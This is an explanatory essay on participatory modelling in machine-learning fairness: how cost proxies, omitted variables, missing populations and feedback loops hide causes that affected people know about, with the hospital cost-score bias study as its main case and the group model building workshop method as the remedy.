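# Participatory modelling and the causal knowledge that data-driven models leave out

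## What do data-driven models leave out, and whose knowledge is it?

Participatory modelling means building a model of a problem together with the people who live with it. The model can be a diagram of causes and effects or a computer simulation, and the people can be farmers who share a river, nurses on a ward or families claiming a benefit. Researchers and planners have worked this way for decades on subjects such as forests and water supplies. Since 2020, some researchers have also proposed it as a remedy for bias in machine learning, arguing that the builders of a system often miss causes that the people it affects could have told them about.

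Machine-learning systems are data-driven models. A computer fits their rules or weights to recorded data, so nobody has to write down how things work. This is convenient, but it leaves no obvious way for the model to include a cause that left no trace in the records. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or runs such a model, or whose life it affects. A hospital manager and a patient are both stakeholders in a system that ranks patients, but the patient is the one subject to its decisions. "Affected people" is the narrower term for those in the patient's position.

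### A score for extra care

Suppose a hospital runs a programme of extra care, in which nurses phone patients at home, and has far fewer places than patients. The managers want a score to rank the patients. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar case to explain how such a score is made. The inputs, or features, are the facts the model receives about each patient, such as age, diagnoses and past visits. The target, or label, is the quantity the model predicts from them. The managers care about "healthcare need", but no database has a column for need, so the builders use a proxy, which is a quantity the database does have, such as the cost of each patient's care, that stands in for need.

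Proxies reflect other causes besides the one they are meant to measure. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed considered length of hospital stay as a measure of how ill people are, and pointed out that a patient may spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff.

Problem formulation is the process of turning a practical goal into a prediction task. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into three decisions: what to predict, from which inputs, and for which population. A bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people may end up predicting the probability of a missed payment. These decisions are not neutral. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observe that a target may correlate with race or gender, that records may measure it less accurately for some groups, and that it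 may be harder to predict for some groups than for others. A builder can encounter all of these problems before fitting a model.

A model can also be trained on the wrong population without anyone noticing at first. One interviewee built a model to flag clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. The interviewee then noticed that doctors had only tested patients who already looked sick, whereas the clinic meant to run the model on every patient. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

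Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they mostly started from the data they had and adjusted what they were predicting until it was workable. One switched from predicting heart complications of diabetes to predicting kidney complications because the former were hard to predict. Another would not go ahead with a model that scored below 0.7 on a standard measure of predictive performance, on which guessing scores 0.5. The interviewees were more flexible about whether the target measured the right thing. Fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own professional networks cannot show how common these practices are, but their accounts are believable, and in them the available records strongly influence what gets predicted.

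A causal model is an explicit statement of what influences what, as a diagram, a set of equations or both. The hospital's score relies on a causal model with an arrow from need to cost, whether or not anybody drew it. Somebody who uses the hospital might add arrows to cost from other factors, such as whether a patient can get time off work or whether the last doctor listened. These factors change what a patient costs without changing how ill the patient is, so a model with only the first arrow makes a patient who stays away look healthy.

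In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from the study of incomes. A dataset may record how much education people have but not who had access to it. Education then looks like a personal attribute, and the account leaves out the institutions behind the difference. They argue that a mechanism missing from the causal model can still be part of the social process.

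Model builders may not be able to recover the missing arrows from the data. Zanna and colleagues tried something close to this by running three standard procedures that search records for causal structure on a public dataset often used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The first drew a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes through factors such as marital status and working hours. The second kept a path from sex and found none from race. The third could confirm only a path from marital status. The records were the same each time, so the differences came from the assumptions built into the procedures. No such procedure can name a cause that nobody recorded, such as inherited wealth.

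Data-driven models sometimes leave out information because someone removed it from the data. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), former students describe an introductory assignment that required them to delete anomalous cases from a dataset before fitting a model. The "noise" included people whose medical histories did not resemble the majority's. The students felt uneasy, but they attributed this to inexperience and carried on.

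### What people know from living with a system

Such people could contribute lived experience, which is first-hand knowledge of a situation gained by living in it. In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) trace the term's popularity to the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey and note that health researchers now often treat lived experience as a form of expertise. They also report the standing criticism that it lacks scientific rigour and is hard to apply to practical questions.

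That criticism is fair to some of what is called lived experience. But a good part of lived experience consists of claims about causes, which can be checked as readily as anyone else's.

Many of the facts that data-driven models leave out concern barriers and the reasons why people do not report problems. American cities run a telephone line, 311, for non-emergency requests such as repairing a broken street light. Georgia Tech's *Involving Communities in Model Design Could Reduce Bias in AI* describes an analysis of 311 records by Erik Johnston, of Arizona State University, and gives language barriers and low trust in government as reasons why poorer and more ethnically diverse communities often do not call. A city that fitted a model to those records would risk treating a neighbourhood that made few calls as one in good repair, even though its residents knew what was broken and why nobody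 had reported it.

People also work around a system or push against it, and its builders may find out late. The head of a data science team at an education company told Guerdan and colleagues about an essay-scoring model that the team had tuned to the field's usual measure of accuracy. The model did well on that measure but almost never gave the top mark. Some students refused to accept this and would submit 30, 40, even 60 attempts to get it. The team had to change the measure.

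Data-driven models can also leave out effects that take years to appear. In *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) simulated a lender over twenty years and tested two policy changes in year ten: halving the credit score required for a loan, and giving longer terms to borrowers with low scores. The lender's profits were almost the same under both policies, but the effects on borrowers differed. The lower threshold raised average credit scores in a group with an 80 per cent chance of repaying a loan. A group with a 60 per cent chance fell further behind, because more of its members got loans and defaulted, and each default sharply lowered the borrower's score. Longer terms improved the scores of both groups. Martin and colleagues made up these numbers, so the simulation shows what can happen but is not evidence about actual lenders.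 Still, a person who had been given an easy loan and defaulted could describe that sequence, while a lender watching profits would have no reason to notice it.

All of these differ from opinions and values, though people mix them together in conversation. "People miss appointments because the clinic is two buses away" is a causal claim, which someone could test by comparing patients who live at different distances. "That clinic is hopeless" is an opinion, perhaps with a causal claim behind it that a careful interviewer could draw out. "The sickest should go first" is a value, which data cannot confirm or refute. Martin and colleagues draw a similar line when they separate people's understanding of a problem into perceived needs and problems, causal theories, and goals and strategies, all coloured by values and emotions. They think affected people should help decide what counts as fair. But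 people have to negotiate disagreements about fairness, while they need evidence to settle why patients miss appointments, and a workshop that doesn't separate the two will have trouble settling either.

### Forrester's argument about sources

The idea that modellers should draw on what people know is much older than machine-learning fairness. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed system dynamics in the 1950s to simulate how a system changes over time when effects feed back on their causes. In 1980, discussing models of the national economy, he argued for using every kind of information and ranked mental information as the most important, followed by written and then numerical information. He discussed these three "data bases" again in *Lessons from System Dynamics Modeling* (1986).

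In *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, Forrester (2009) asks readers to imagine that everyone at their workplace leaves at ten o'clock one morning and is replaced by people who can read but have no experience of the place. The replacements have all the written instructions and policies. Forrester predicts chaos. If that is right, most of the knowledge that keeps an institution running is in people's heads, less of it is in written records, and very little is in numerical data. Forrester complained that most analysis in the social sciences had nevertheless been confined to numerical data.

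This is a good argument that much knowledge goes unrecorded, but it does not establish that the knowledge is correct, a distinction Forrester was careful to make. In Forrester's view, people often know the separate parts of a system well, including who deals with whom, what each person wants, and what information they have when they decide. They are unreliable about how the parts will behave together, so Forrester wanted a simulation for that. Forrester's favourite illustration was a model of a city with a perfect job-training programme that cost nothing and moved people straight into skilled work. Adding the programme raised unemployment in the model, and Forrester needed a day to work out why. Employers had stopped doing their own training, the new skilled workers competed with the old ones, and the programme's fame drew unemployed people from other cities. Forrester then asked people who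 ran real job-training programmes whether they had ever seen this happen, and was told, "Of course, when that happens we go to another city."

The anecdote is Forrester's own, so it deserves limited weight. It is still interesting because the practitioners knew the result before the simulation produced it, and nobody had asked them.

Forrester's principle of using the mental database left open whose minds to consult. Forrester developed the city model, published as *Urban Dynamics* in 1969, through work with a former mayor, John Collins, and several people from Boston business and politics. Critics objected that the model reproduced the assumptions of Forrester and these collaborators, and neglected people with lived experience of cities and people with other political views. Martin and colleagues credit that criticism with pushing the field towards group model building, in which a facilitator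 helps a group build a system dynamics model together.

*Eliciting Group Knowledge for Model-Building* (Richardson, Vennix and colleagues, 1989) found that modellers widely accepted the importance of group knowledge but had done little systematic work on how best to draw it out. Participatory methods nevertheless spread from management to the care of forests and rivers, and to public health, where teams used them on maternal and child health, alcohol abuse and mental health services in Afghanistan. They reached machine learning in 2020 and have since reached social services. *Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services* (Ahrweiler and Gilbert, 2026) collects work from a nine-country project on AI in benefit decisions.

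### The argument of 2020

Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), a group from Google, DeepMind and the consultancy System Stars, connected participatory modelling to machine learning in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. They proposed community based system dynamics, which is group model building with the added aim of training a community to build and use such models itself.

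1. Turning a goal into a prediction task rests on the builders' theories about what causes what.
2. Those theories come out of the builders' own accumulated experience, filtered through their view of the world.
3. The product managers, analysts and engineers who do this work often lack the experience of the people whom the system will affect most.
4. Their theories will therefore tend to miss causes that matter to those people, and because the theories stay unspoken, nobody is likely to catch the omission.
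5. So in high-stakes settings the affected people should help to form an explicit causal model as part of problem formulation.

It is hard to dispute that a builder who uses cost as a proxy for need has to believe that sicker patients of every background cost more in the past and that nothing else relevant drives cost. But false beliefs of this sort may not be the main problem. The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest that builders sometimes know that a target is flawed and use it anyway because it is the one they have. A workshop would not help them much unless the participants also found a better target or persuaded someone to collect the data for one.

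The link between theories and experience seems to me too weak to support the claim that only experience can supply a cause.

Builders can also read the research on access to care, or ask a nurse. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, the companion paper by Martin and colleagues, suggests a possible reply. Nobody can test or improve a theory that nobody has stated, so the builders may have no reason to read the research.

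That paper treats society as a complex adaptive system, in which many members keep adjusting to each other and effects are delayed and feed back into the system. No one can see the whole system, so everyone's causal theory of it is incomplete, whether they are an engineer or a person affected by the product. This is a reason to pool theories and to treat no one's as final. Martin and colleagues find four weaknesses in the usual way of developing products. The teams are too alike, and they do not design for feedback and delay. They leave their causal theories implicit, so they base decisions on the data they have instead of on what might be relevant. They also exclude the people most vulnerable to unfair results while the product is still an idea.

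Their advice on missing data is close to Forrester's. A modeller who leaves out a variable because there are no numbers for it has assumed that its effect is zero, which they call "probably the wrongest assumption of them all". They recommend getting an estimate from people who know the situation and varying it to see how much the result depends on it. A simulation can run on such an estimate, but a data-driven model needs a value for each input and a recorded outcome to fit. The 2020 papers largely leave open how to move from one kind of model to the other.

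Martin and colleagues discuss a real algorithm that used health spending as a proxy for need. It underrated the needs of Black patients, who had spent less on care because they had worse access to it. If African American community members with experience of the US healthcare system had taken part in the problem formulation on equal terms, Martin and colleagues write, "it is likely this undesired outcome could have been averted". This is a judgement about a workshop that never took place. For it to hold, someone in the workshop would have had to point out that worse access lowers spending, and the builders would have had to give up a convenient target as a result.

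## How does a model built from data lose causes that affected people know about?

The algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs remains the best-documented case of a model losing a cause. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used records that outsiders almost never get: the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and the patients' later health. It traced the fault to the target. A model can also lose causes when its target is sound, and some of those losses are harder to see.

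### Spending in place of illness

A large academic hospital used the score to choose patients for a programme that gave them dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile. It referred other patients above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

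Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, using data from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at any given score. If the score had measured need, Black and white patients with equal scores would have been about equally ill.

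The researchers ran a simulation to measure how this gap affected places on the programme. They replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, and repeated this until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Costs explained the gap. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and more dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers looked to earlier studies for other explanations, most of which a patient could have given. Some people have no transport, or no time because of jobs and children. Some distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one experiment, Black patients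 took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, which differed only in their target, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
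|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice between the three targets nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though all three look defensible. The doctors who had the final say on most patients corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

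The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to replace the target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

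Changing the target alone removed most of the bias, which is strong evidence about the mechanism. But a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Patients who stay away from doctors look healthier on this measure too, so the true gap in illness may have been larger than the measured one.

### Why the score could pass a fairness test

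A builder who had tested the original score for racial bias by comparing the costs of Black and white patients with the same score would have found almost none. At the median score, care for Black patients later cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. The score was calibrated when the outcome was cost, meaning that equal scores went with equal costs in both groups.

Most standard fairness tests share this weakness. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) defines several, including equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same rates of true and false positives in each group, and equal opportunity, which requires only the same rate of true positives. Both compare the model's predictions with the recorded outcome. If that outcome understates one group's need, a model that reproduces the understatement will do well. More accurate cost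 predictions could not have helped, because Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so a Black patient who costs the same as a white patient will usually be sicker.

Demographic parity requires a model to select the same proportion of each group, and it does not use the recorded outcome. Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the cut-off, so the algorithm appeared to favour them. A regulator who insisted on equal proportions would have wrongly taken places away from Black patients.

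Kusner and Loftus make a similar point about lending in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, a 2020 *Nature* comment reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A lender can satisfy equal opportunity by approving the same share of disabled and non-disabled people among those who repay. But fewer disabled people will be able to repay if employers discriminate against them, and the test takes repayment as given.

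Builders still test models against the outcomes they were built to predict. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes models for Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and checks for bias in cost prediction by comparing predicted with observed costs in each ethnic group. This is a sensible way to check whether a model misjudges a group's costs, but the 2019 score would have passed the same test.

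A better check compares the target with something closer to what the builder cares about. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) proposes that, before deployment, developers and hospitals ask what the target measures and for whom, and link insurance claims to clinical data to find out. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a way to compare candidate targets on a small sample, using the cost example with 1,024 patients. Both approaches work only if someone has recorded a better candidate.

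### What has happened to cost scores since

The day after the study came out, New York's financial and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth, the insurance group that used the algorithm. They asked the company to either show that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review.

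In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule barring discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Fierce Healthcare reported that the term covers tools for predicting risk and allocating resources, which fits the cost score. A court later struck out the parts of the rule on gender identity, but the rest remained in force in June 2026, according to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026).

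A month later HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which had let the department act against practices that harmed one racial group more than another, even without intent to discriminate. The July change did not repeal the 2024 rule, which rests on a different statute. Investigators may still use statistical disparities as evidence of intent, but they would have had trouble finding intent behind the cost score, because it left out race and its bias came from a choice that most of the industry had made.

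Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that Medicaid programmes still typically choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs or hospital use. They tested an alternative with 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme would reduce that risk. Patients with high predicted costs may not benefit from the programme. For example, a phone call from a care coordinator will not help a patient in a coma.

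The two rankings shared only 20.4 per cent of their top patients. Two doctors reviewed them and found that the new ranking favoured people at an earlier stage of illness who had other troubles, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a medicine or recently losing reliable access to food. Emergency visits and hospital stays were 92.4 per thousand patient-months lower than the expected 187.5.

That effect is suspiciously large. The programme reached about 31 per cent of the patients, and visits among them fell by 208.4 per thousand patient-months. This accounts for roughly 64 of the overall fall of 92.4, so the rest would have to come from patients it did not reach. The clinics may therefore have differed in something besides the ranking. They were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers work for the company that ran the programme. The small overlap between the rankings is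 easier to believe, and it shows how much a ranking still depends on the target.

### A cause that nobody wrote down

Choosing a better target would not help a clinic that wants to know why patients miss appointments but has no record of how they travel. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias, and a short derivation gives its size. Suppose that an outcome Y depends on a recorded cause X and an unrecorded cause U:

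Y = bX + cU + e

Here b is the effect of X, c is the effect of U, and e is random error. Suppose also that U tends to rise or fall with X:

U = dX + v

where v is noise unrelated to X. The number d only describes how the two go together, so X does not have to cause U. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

Y = bX + c(dX + v) + e = (b + cd)X + (cv + e)

Fitting a line to X and Y alone therefore gives a slope close to b + cd, when the true effect of X is b. The error, cd, disappears only if U has no effect on the outcome (c = 0) or does not vary with X (d = 0). Adding more patients brings the slope closer to b + cd, so it does not remove the error.

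Suppose the clinic wants to know whether reminder calls reduce missed appointments. Each call actually prevents half a missed appointment a year, so b = −0.5. Each bus a patient has to take adds one missed appointment, so c = 1. The receptionists know who struggles to get there and call those patients more often. Each additional call is therefore associated with 0.8 more buses, so d = 0.8. The fitted slope is −0.5 + (1 × 0.8) = 0.3. Each call appears to add 0.3 missed appointments, and a manager who trusted the figure might stop the calls. Any receptionist could have explained that the patients who got more calls also had harder journeys. If the clinic recorded the number of buses and included it in the model, the estimated effect of a call would return to −0.5.

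Such causes can be recorded if it is somebody's job to ask about them. Some American hospitals employ patient navigators, who help people arrange care and deal with barriers to it. *Predicting Social Determinants of Health in Patient Navigation* (Iacobelli, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the logs of navigators who worked with 330 women in and around Chicago's Chinatown. After each contact, the navigator noted any barriers from a list of 22 categories, including transport, childcare, fear and conflicts with work.

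Ordinary clinics rarely have such a list. Iacobelli and colleagues mention that doctors lack time, have no standard questions to ask and have little incentive to enter the answers. They add that patients may be reluctant to disclose a barrier, and that a navigator often needs more than one conversation to uncover it. A hospital that added 22 boxes to its intake form might therefore find many of them left blank. The researchers also tried to predict the barriers from demographic data and navigators' notes. This is a poor substitute for asking patients, because the best model was right 71.3 per cent of the time and its accuracy varied widely between barriers.

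### People who never reach the records

A survey of patients can show why they miss appointments, but it will not reach people who never made one. In a hypothetical example, two districts each have a thousand residents, 200 of whom need help with their mental health. In the first district, 80 per cent of them go to a clinic because it is nearby and they trust it, while in the second only 30 per cent go.

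| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 200 | 200 |
| Share who seek help | 80% | 30% |
| People in the records | 160 | 60 |
| People in need but not in the records | 40 | 140 |

A model fitted to clinic records will estimate the rate of need at 16 per cent in the first district and 6 per cent in the second, where poor access makes need look lower than it is. If the city distributes money according to these estimates, the first district gets 73 per cent of it, although the second has more than three times as many people going without help.

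The clinic records cannot correct this. A recorded rate is the rate of need multiplied by the chance that a person in need enters the records. A rate of 6 per cent could mean that 20 per cent of people need help and 30 per cent of them seek it, or that 6 per cent need help and all of them seek it. To tell which is true, the city would have to learn about the people who stayed away, for instance by surveying a random sample of residents or asking people who know why their neighbours don't go. The same arithmetic applies to calls about broken street lights.

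In some areas, the people missing from the data are the ones who matter most. Since 2011, authorities in England and Wales have had to review deaths related to domestic abuse, using information from services, families and friends. Cook, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *A collaborative approach to applying Natural Language Processing*, plan to analyse these reviews by computer and asked organisations in the field which questions mattered to them. One question, which Cook and colleagues rated as high in impact and challenging to answer, was how many victims had not been known to any agency. They report that authorities have commissioned about 1,200 reviews, but only 611 are in the public library.

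Records can also include people but lack some information about them. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) concerns a risk score that uses family history of disease, which is recorded less completely for some racial groups than for others. Without race as an input, the score underpredicted the risk of Black participants. Adding race raised the share of Black participants in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. Race roughly corrected for the missing information, though a complete family history would presumably have worked better.

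*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a case similar to the coeliac model. The Framingham score for heart disease worked well for white people of European descent but overestimated average risk in other populations.

### Different causal stories, identical records

Suppose now that the records are complete and include everyone. They may still leave open which way the causes run. Take three facts about a patient: X is missing appointments often, Y is having an illness that is out of control, and Z is being out of work. One account is that people who miss appointments get sicker and then lose their jobs:

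X → Y → Z

The reverse is that people lose their jobs, fall ill from the strain or the loss of income, and become too unwell to keep appointments:

X ← Y ← Z

Write P(Y|X) for the probability of Y given X. The first diagram says that the probability of any combination of the three facts is P(X) × P(Y|X) × P(Z|Y). The rules of probability allow this to be rewritten:

P(X) × P(Y|X) × P(Z|Y)
= P(X|Y) × P(Y) × P(Z|Y)
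= P(X|Y) × P(Y|Z) × P(Z)

The last line matches the second diagram, so any set of probabilities that fits one diagram also fits the other. Both imply that X and Z are related, and that the relation disappears among patients with the same value of Y. Neither implies any other independence. Data from more patients would improve the estimates of these probabilities but wouldn't show which diagram is correct.

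The choice between the two diagrams matters as soon as anyone acts. Suppose each fact is true of half the patients, X and Y match in 80 per cent of them, and Y and Z also match in 80 per cent. Then X and Z match in 68 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose the clinic starts a transport service, and no patients miss appointments often any more. The share of patients out of work falls from 50 to 32 per cent if the first diagram is right, but stays at 50 per cent if the second is. In the second case, the clinic would have done better to help people keep their jobs.

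Records can rule out some diagrams. If missed appointments and unemployment were separate causes of illness (X → Y ← Z), they would be unrelated in the population as a whole but related among patients with the same state of health. Enough data would reveal that pattern. But many diagrams imply the same patterns as others, so no amount of such data can separate them. This is one reason the search procedures that Zanna and colleagues tried needed assumptions to draw their arrows.

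Kusner and Loftus point out that data on visa decisions could look identical whether or not an applicant's religion affects the decision. They recommend experiments, such as showing doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name suggesting ethnicity. But few aspects of a person's life are as easy to change as a name on a form, so they also want expert knowledge, including qualitative research, to help decide where the arrows in the causal diagram go and which unobserved causes to add.

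Affected people can often say in what order events happened. A patient who lost a job in March and fell ill in June remembers a sequence that an annual snapshot does not record. One such account does not show that most patients followed the same path, and people can be wrong about why they fell ill. But several such accounts would give the clinic a reason to collect dates, which can rule out one of the diagrams.

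### Decisions that change later data

Once people use a model to make decisions, those decisions affect the data they will use to train the next one. Martin and colleagues point out that most machine-learning tools work on static snapshots, which do not show this feedback.

The city has recorded 160 people in need in the first of the two districts and 60 in the second. It hires outreach workers who can find 40 more people a year and sends them to the first district because its recorded need is higher. They find all 40 people there who had been going without help. The next year's records show 200 people and 60, and the city concludes that it chose the right district, although 140 people in the second are still going without help. Dividing the workers in proportion to recorded need would not correct the error. They would find about 29 people in the first district and 11 in the second, and the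 ratio of recorded need between the districts would stay the same.

Feedback can also work in the opposite direction. If extra care keeps patients out of hospital, their records will show few hospital visits, and a new model may rate similar patients as low-risk, so that they miss out on the care that kept the earlier patients well. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider this in their study because the hospital used the score to allocate places in the programme. If the programme had greatly improved patients' health within the year, their health would not have been a fair test of the score. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

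*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* explains that a hospital may offer places equally and still end up with unequal enrolment, because whether patients accept depends on whether staff can contact them, have their trust and share a language with them. Builders cannot see this part of the loop in advance, so the paper recommends that hospitals keep reporting who enrols and compare this with clinical need.

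Delay makes the loop harder to notice. In another of Kusner and Loftus's examples, a single parent who wins a scholarship can work fewer hours, study more, get better grades and eventually enter law school. The student would probably see the connection at once, but a model trained to predict this year's grades would miss most of it because the scholarship changes how the student will do in later years.

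### What better data would fix

More records of the same kind would not fix any of these problems, because they reduce only random error and these errors are systematic. Other kinds of data would help more. Recording a missing cause removes omitted-variable bias, provided the target is sound. A survey of people who do not use a service can correct for their absence from the data. A direct measure of need can replace a bad proxy, but somebody first has to recognise that the proxy is bad. Choosing between causal diagrams takes dates, experiments or outside knowledge. To separate a model's influence from everything else, an organisation needs a history of its decisions, long follow-up and ideally some decisions made at random.

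These repairs can also interfere with each other. Suppose a patient's yearly cost is $2,000 for each illness minus $1,500 for each barrier to getting care. Two patients have four illnesses each, but one faces no barriers and costs $8,000, while the other faces three and costs $3,500. A cost model that uses only the number of illnesses gives them the same score, which is right, because they are equally ill. If the builders ask patients about barriers and add the answers as an input, the model predicts costs perfectly but ranks the second patient far below the first, so the patients who reported barriers lose their places.

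Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Let D be the change in the prediction that results from adding an input, X the inputs already in the model, and Y the true outcome. Their result amounts to this:

change in average squared error = average of D² − 2 × average covariance of D and Y, given X

The first term can only increase the error. The second reduces the error if the new input moves predictions in the same direction as the true outcome, and increases it further if the input moves them in the opposite direction. Adding information generally helps when a proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, but can hurt when the proxy has causes of its own.

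The main example is the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. For the same reason, that person is more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood in a model will therefore improve its predictions of arrests but may worsen its predictions of crime.

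Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict costs, one using all 150 available inputs and the other using 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. They could check this because the dataset included a measure of health as well as costs. A builder who has only the proxy cannot calculate how an input relates to the true outcome, and has to rely on a causal account instead.

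## How does a group turn its experience into a causal diagram and a simulation?

Group model building is one way to get such an account. About ten people meet for a day or two, or for several shorter sessions, and work through exercises that practitioners call scripts. Each script has a purpose, a list of materials and a rough length, and the online collection Scriptapedia publishes many of them. The group produces a diagram of causes and effects, and sometimes a simulation.

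Martin and colleagues illustrate the method with a lender that uses credit scores to decide who gets a loan. They draw two diagrams of the lender but give no equations or numbers, so the equations and numbers below are invented.

### Who takes part and who does what

The choice of participants limits which causes can come up. D'Hooghe, Inaç and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the complex systems driving the perceived obesogenic environment among adults*, wanted to know why disadvantaged residents of two Flemish municipalities ate unhealthily and walked too little. They recruited seven of these residents, seven local policymakers and seven people from local organisations. The residents had to meet at least two of four criteria: no higher education, little or no paid work, money troubles, and a self-rated social position of five or less out of ten. The residents had already discussed the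 subject in focus groups, and the policymakers had seen the results. The two workshops had ten and eleven participants, within the recommended range of six to fifteen.

The lender might invite loan officers, people who have repaid a loan and people who have defaulted. It could easily forget to invite the people it turned down, because it has no record of what they did next.

Running the meeting is usually too much for one person. In the late 1980s, George Richardson was modelling malpractice insurance with a group of five and found that explaining the model got in the way of drawing out what the others knew. In *Teamwork in Group Model Building*, Richardson and Andersen recommend dividing the work into five roles. The facilitator leads the discussion and draws out what people know. The modeller ignores the group's dynamics and sketches the model, looks for unstated assumptions and shows the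 group a clearer version of what it has said. A recorder takes notes, and a process coach watches how people are getting on. Richardson and Andersen's coach was not a system dynamics modeller and so noticed when jargon was putting people off. The gatekeeper, who belongs to or is close to the client organisation, helps choose the participants and frame the problem.

*Dynamics of sustained use and abandonment of clean cooking systems* describes how the facilitator and the modeller work together. The modeller draws a diagram while community members tell their stories, and asks questions at the facilitator's invitation. In that project, the team reviewed the diagram over lunch, and in the afternoon the community facilitator asked about the gaps.

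Community based system dynamics (CBSD) uses the same exercises, but its goal is a community of practice that grows over repeated projects, according to Bleijenbergh and Fokkinga's review of Peter Hovmand's 2014 book on the method. For this longer-term aim, it is more important that the first workshop includes people who already do outreach and have ties throughout the community than that it includes every decision maker, according to Children's Healthy Living's *Group Model Building Facilitation Guide* (2024), which came out of workshops on children's diets in Hawaii, American Samoa and elsewhere in the Pacific. Participants in one workshop can help to run the next, and team members can take on more of the modeller's role as they gain experience.

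The guide also advises against using CBSD in a disaster, when people need to decide what to do and have no time to learn a new method. The method is unsuitable for problems without feedback, and it cannot replace relationships that an organisation has not built. By this standard, a company that held one workshop to improve one product would be doing ordinary group model building, even if all the participants came from the affected community.

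### Agreeing on the problem

Many workshops open with an exercise called "hopes and fears". Everyone writes their hopes for the project on paper of one colour and their fears on another, then reads them out. In *Anatomy of a group model-building intervention*, Luna-Reyes, Martinez-Moyano and colleagues (2006) report that one fear at their workshop was "This is a waste of time". The workshop, held in Albany, New York, was about how government agencies and shelter managers had worked together on a computer system for homelessness services. The participants were researchers who had studied the project, so the paper is a good record of the procedure but not an example of affected people building a model.

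The group then draws graphs over time. Children's Healthy Living allows 45 minutes for this. Each sheet of paper shows one variable, with time along the bottom and a dashed line marking the present. Participants can continue the curve past the present in up to three ways, showing what they hope for, expect and fear. They explain their most important graphs to the group, and a team member sorts the graphs into clusters on the wall. The group settles on one graph, which modellers call the reference mode, and the model has to account for its shape.

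The graph a group chooses affects what its model has to include. A loan officer might draw the lender's profits rising steadily. A borrower might draw the average credit scores of two neighbourhoods, which start 100 points apart and drift further apart. If the group chooses the borrower's graph, the model has to go beyond the lender's accounts and include whatever makes the gap grow.

### Drawing the loops

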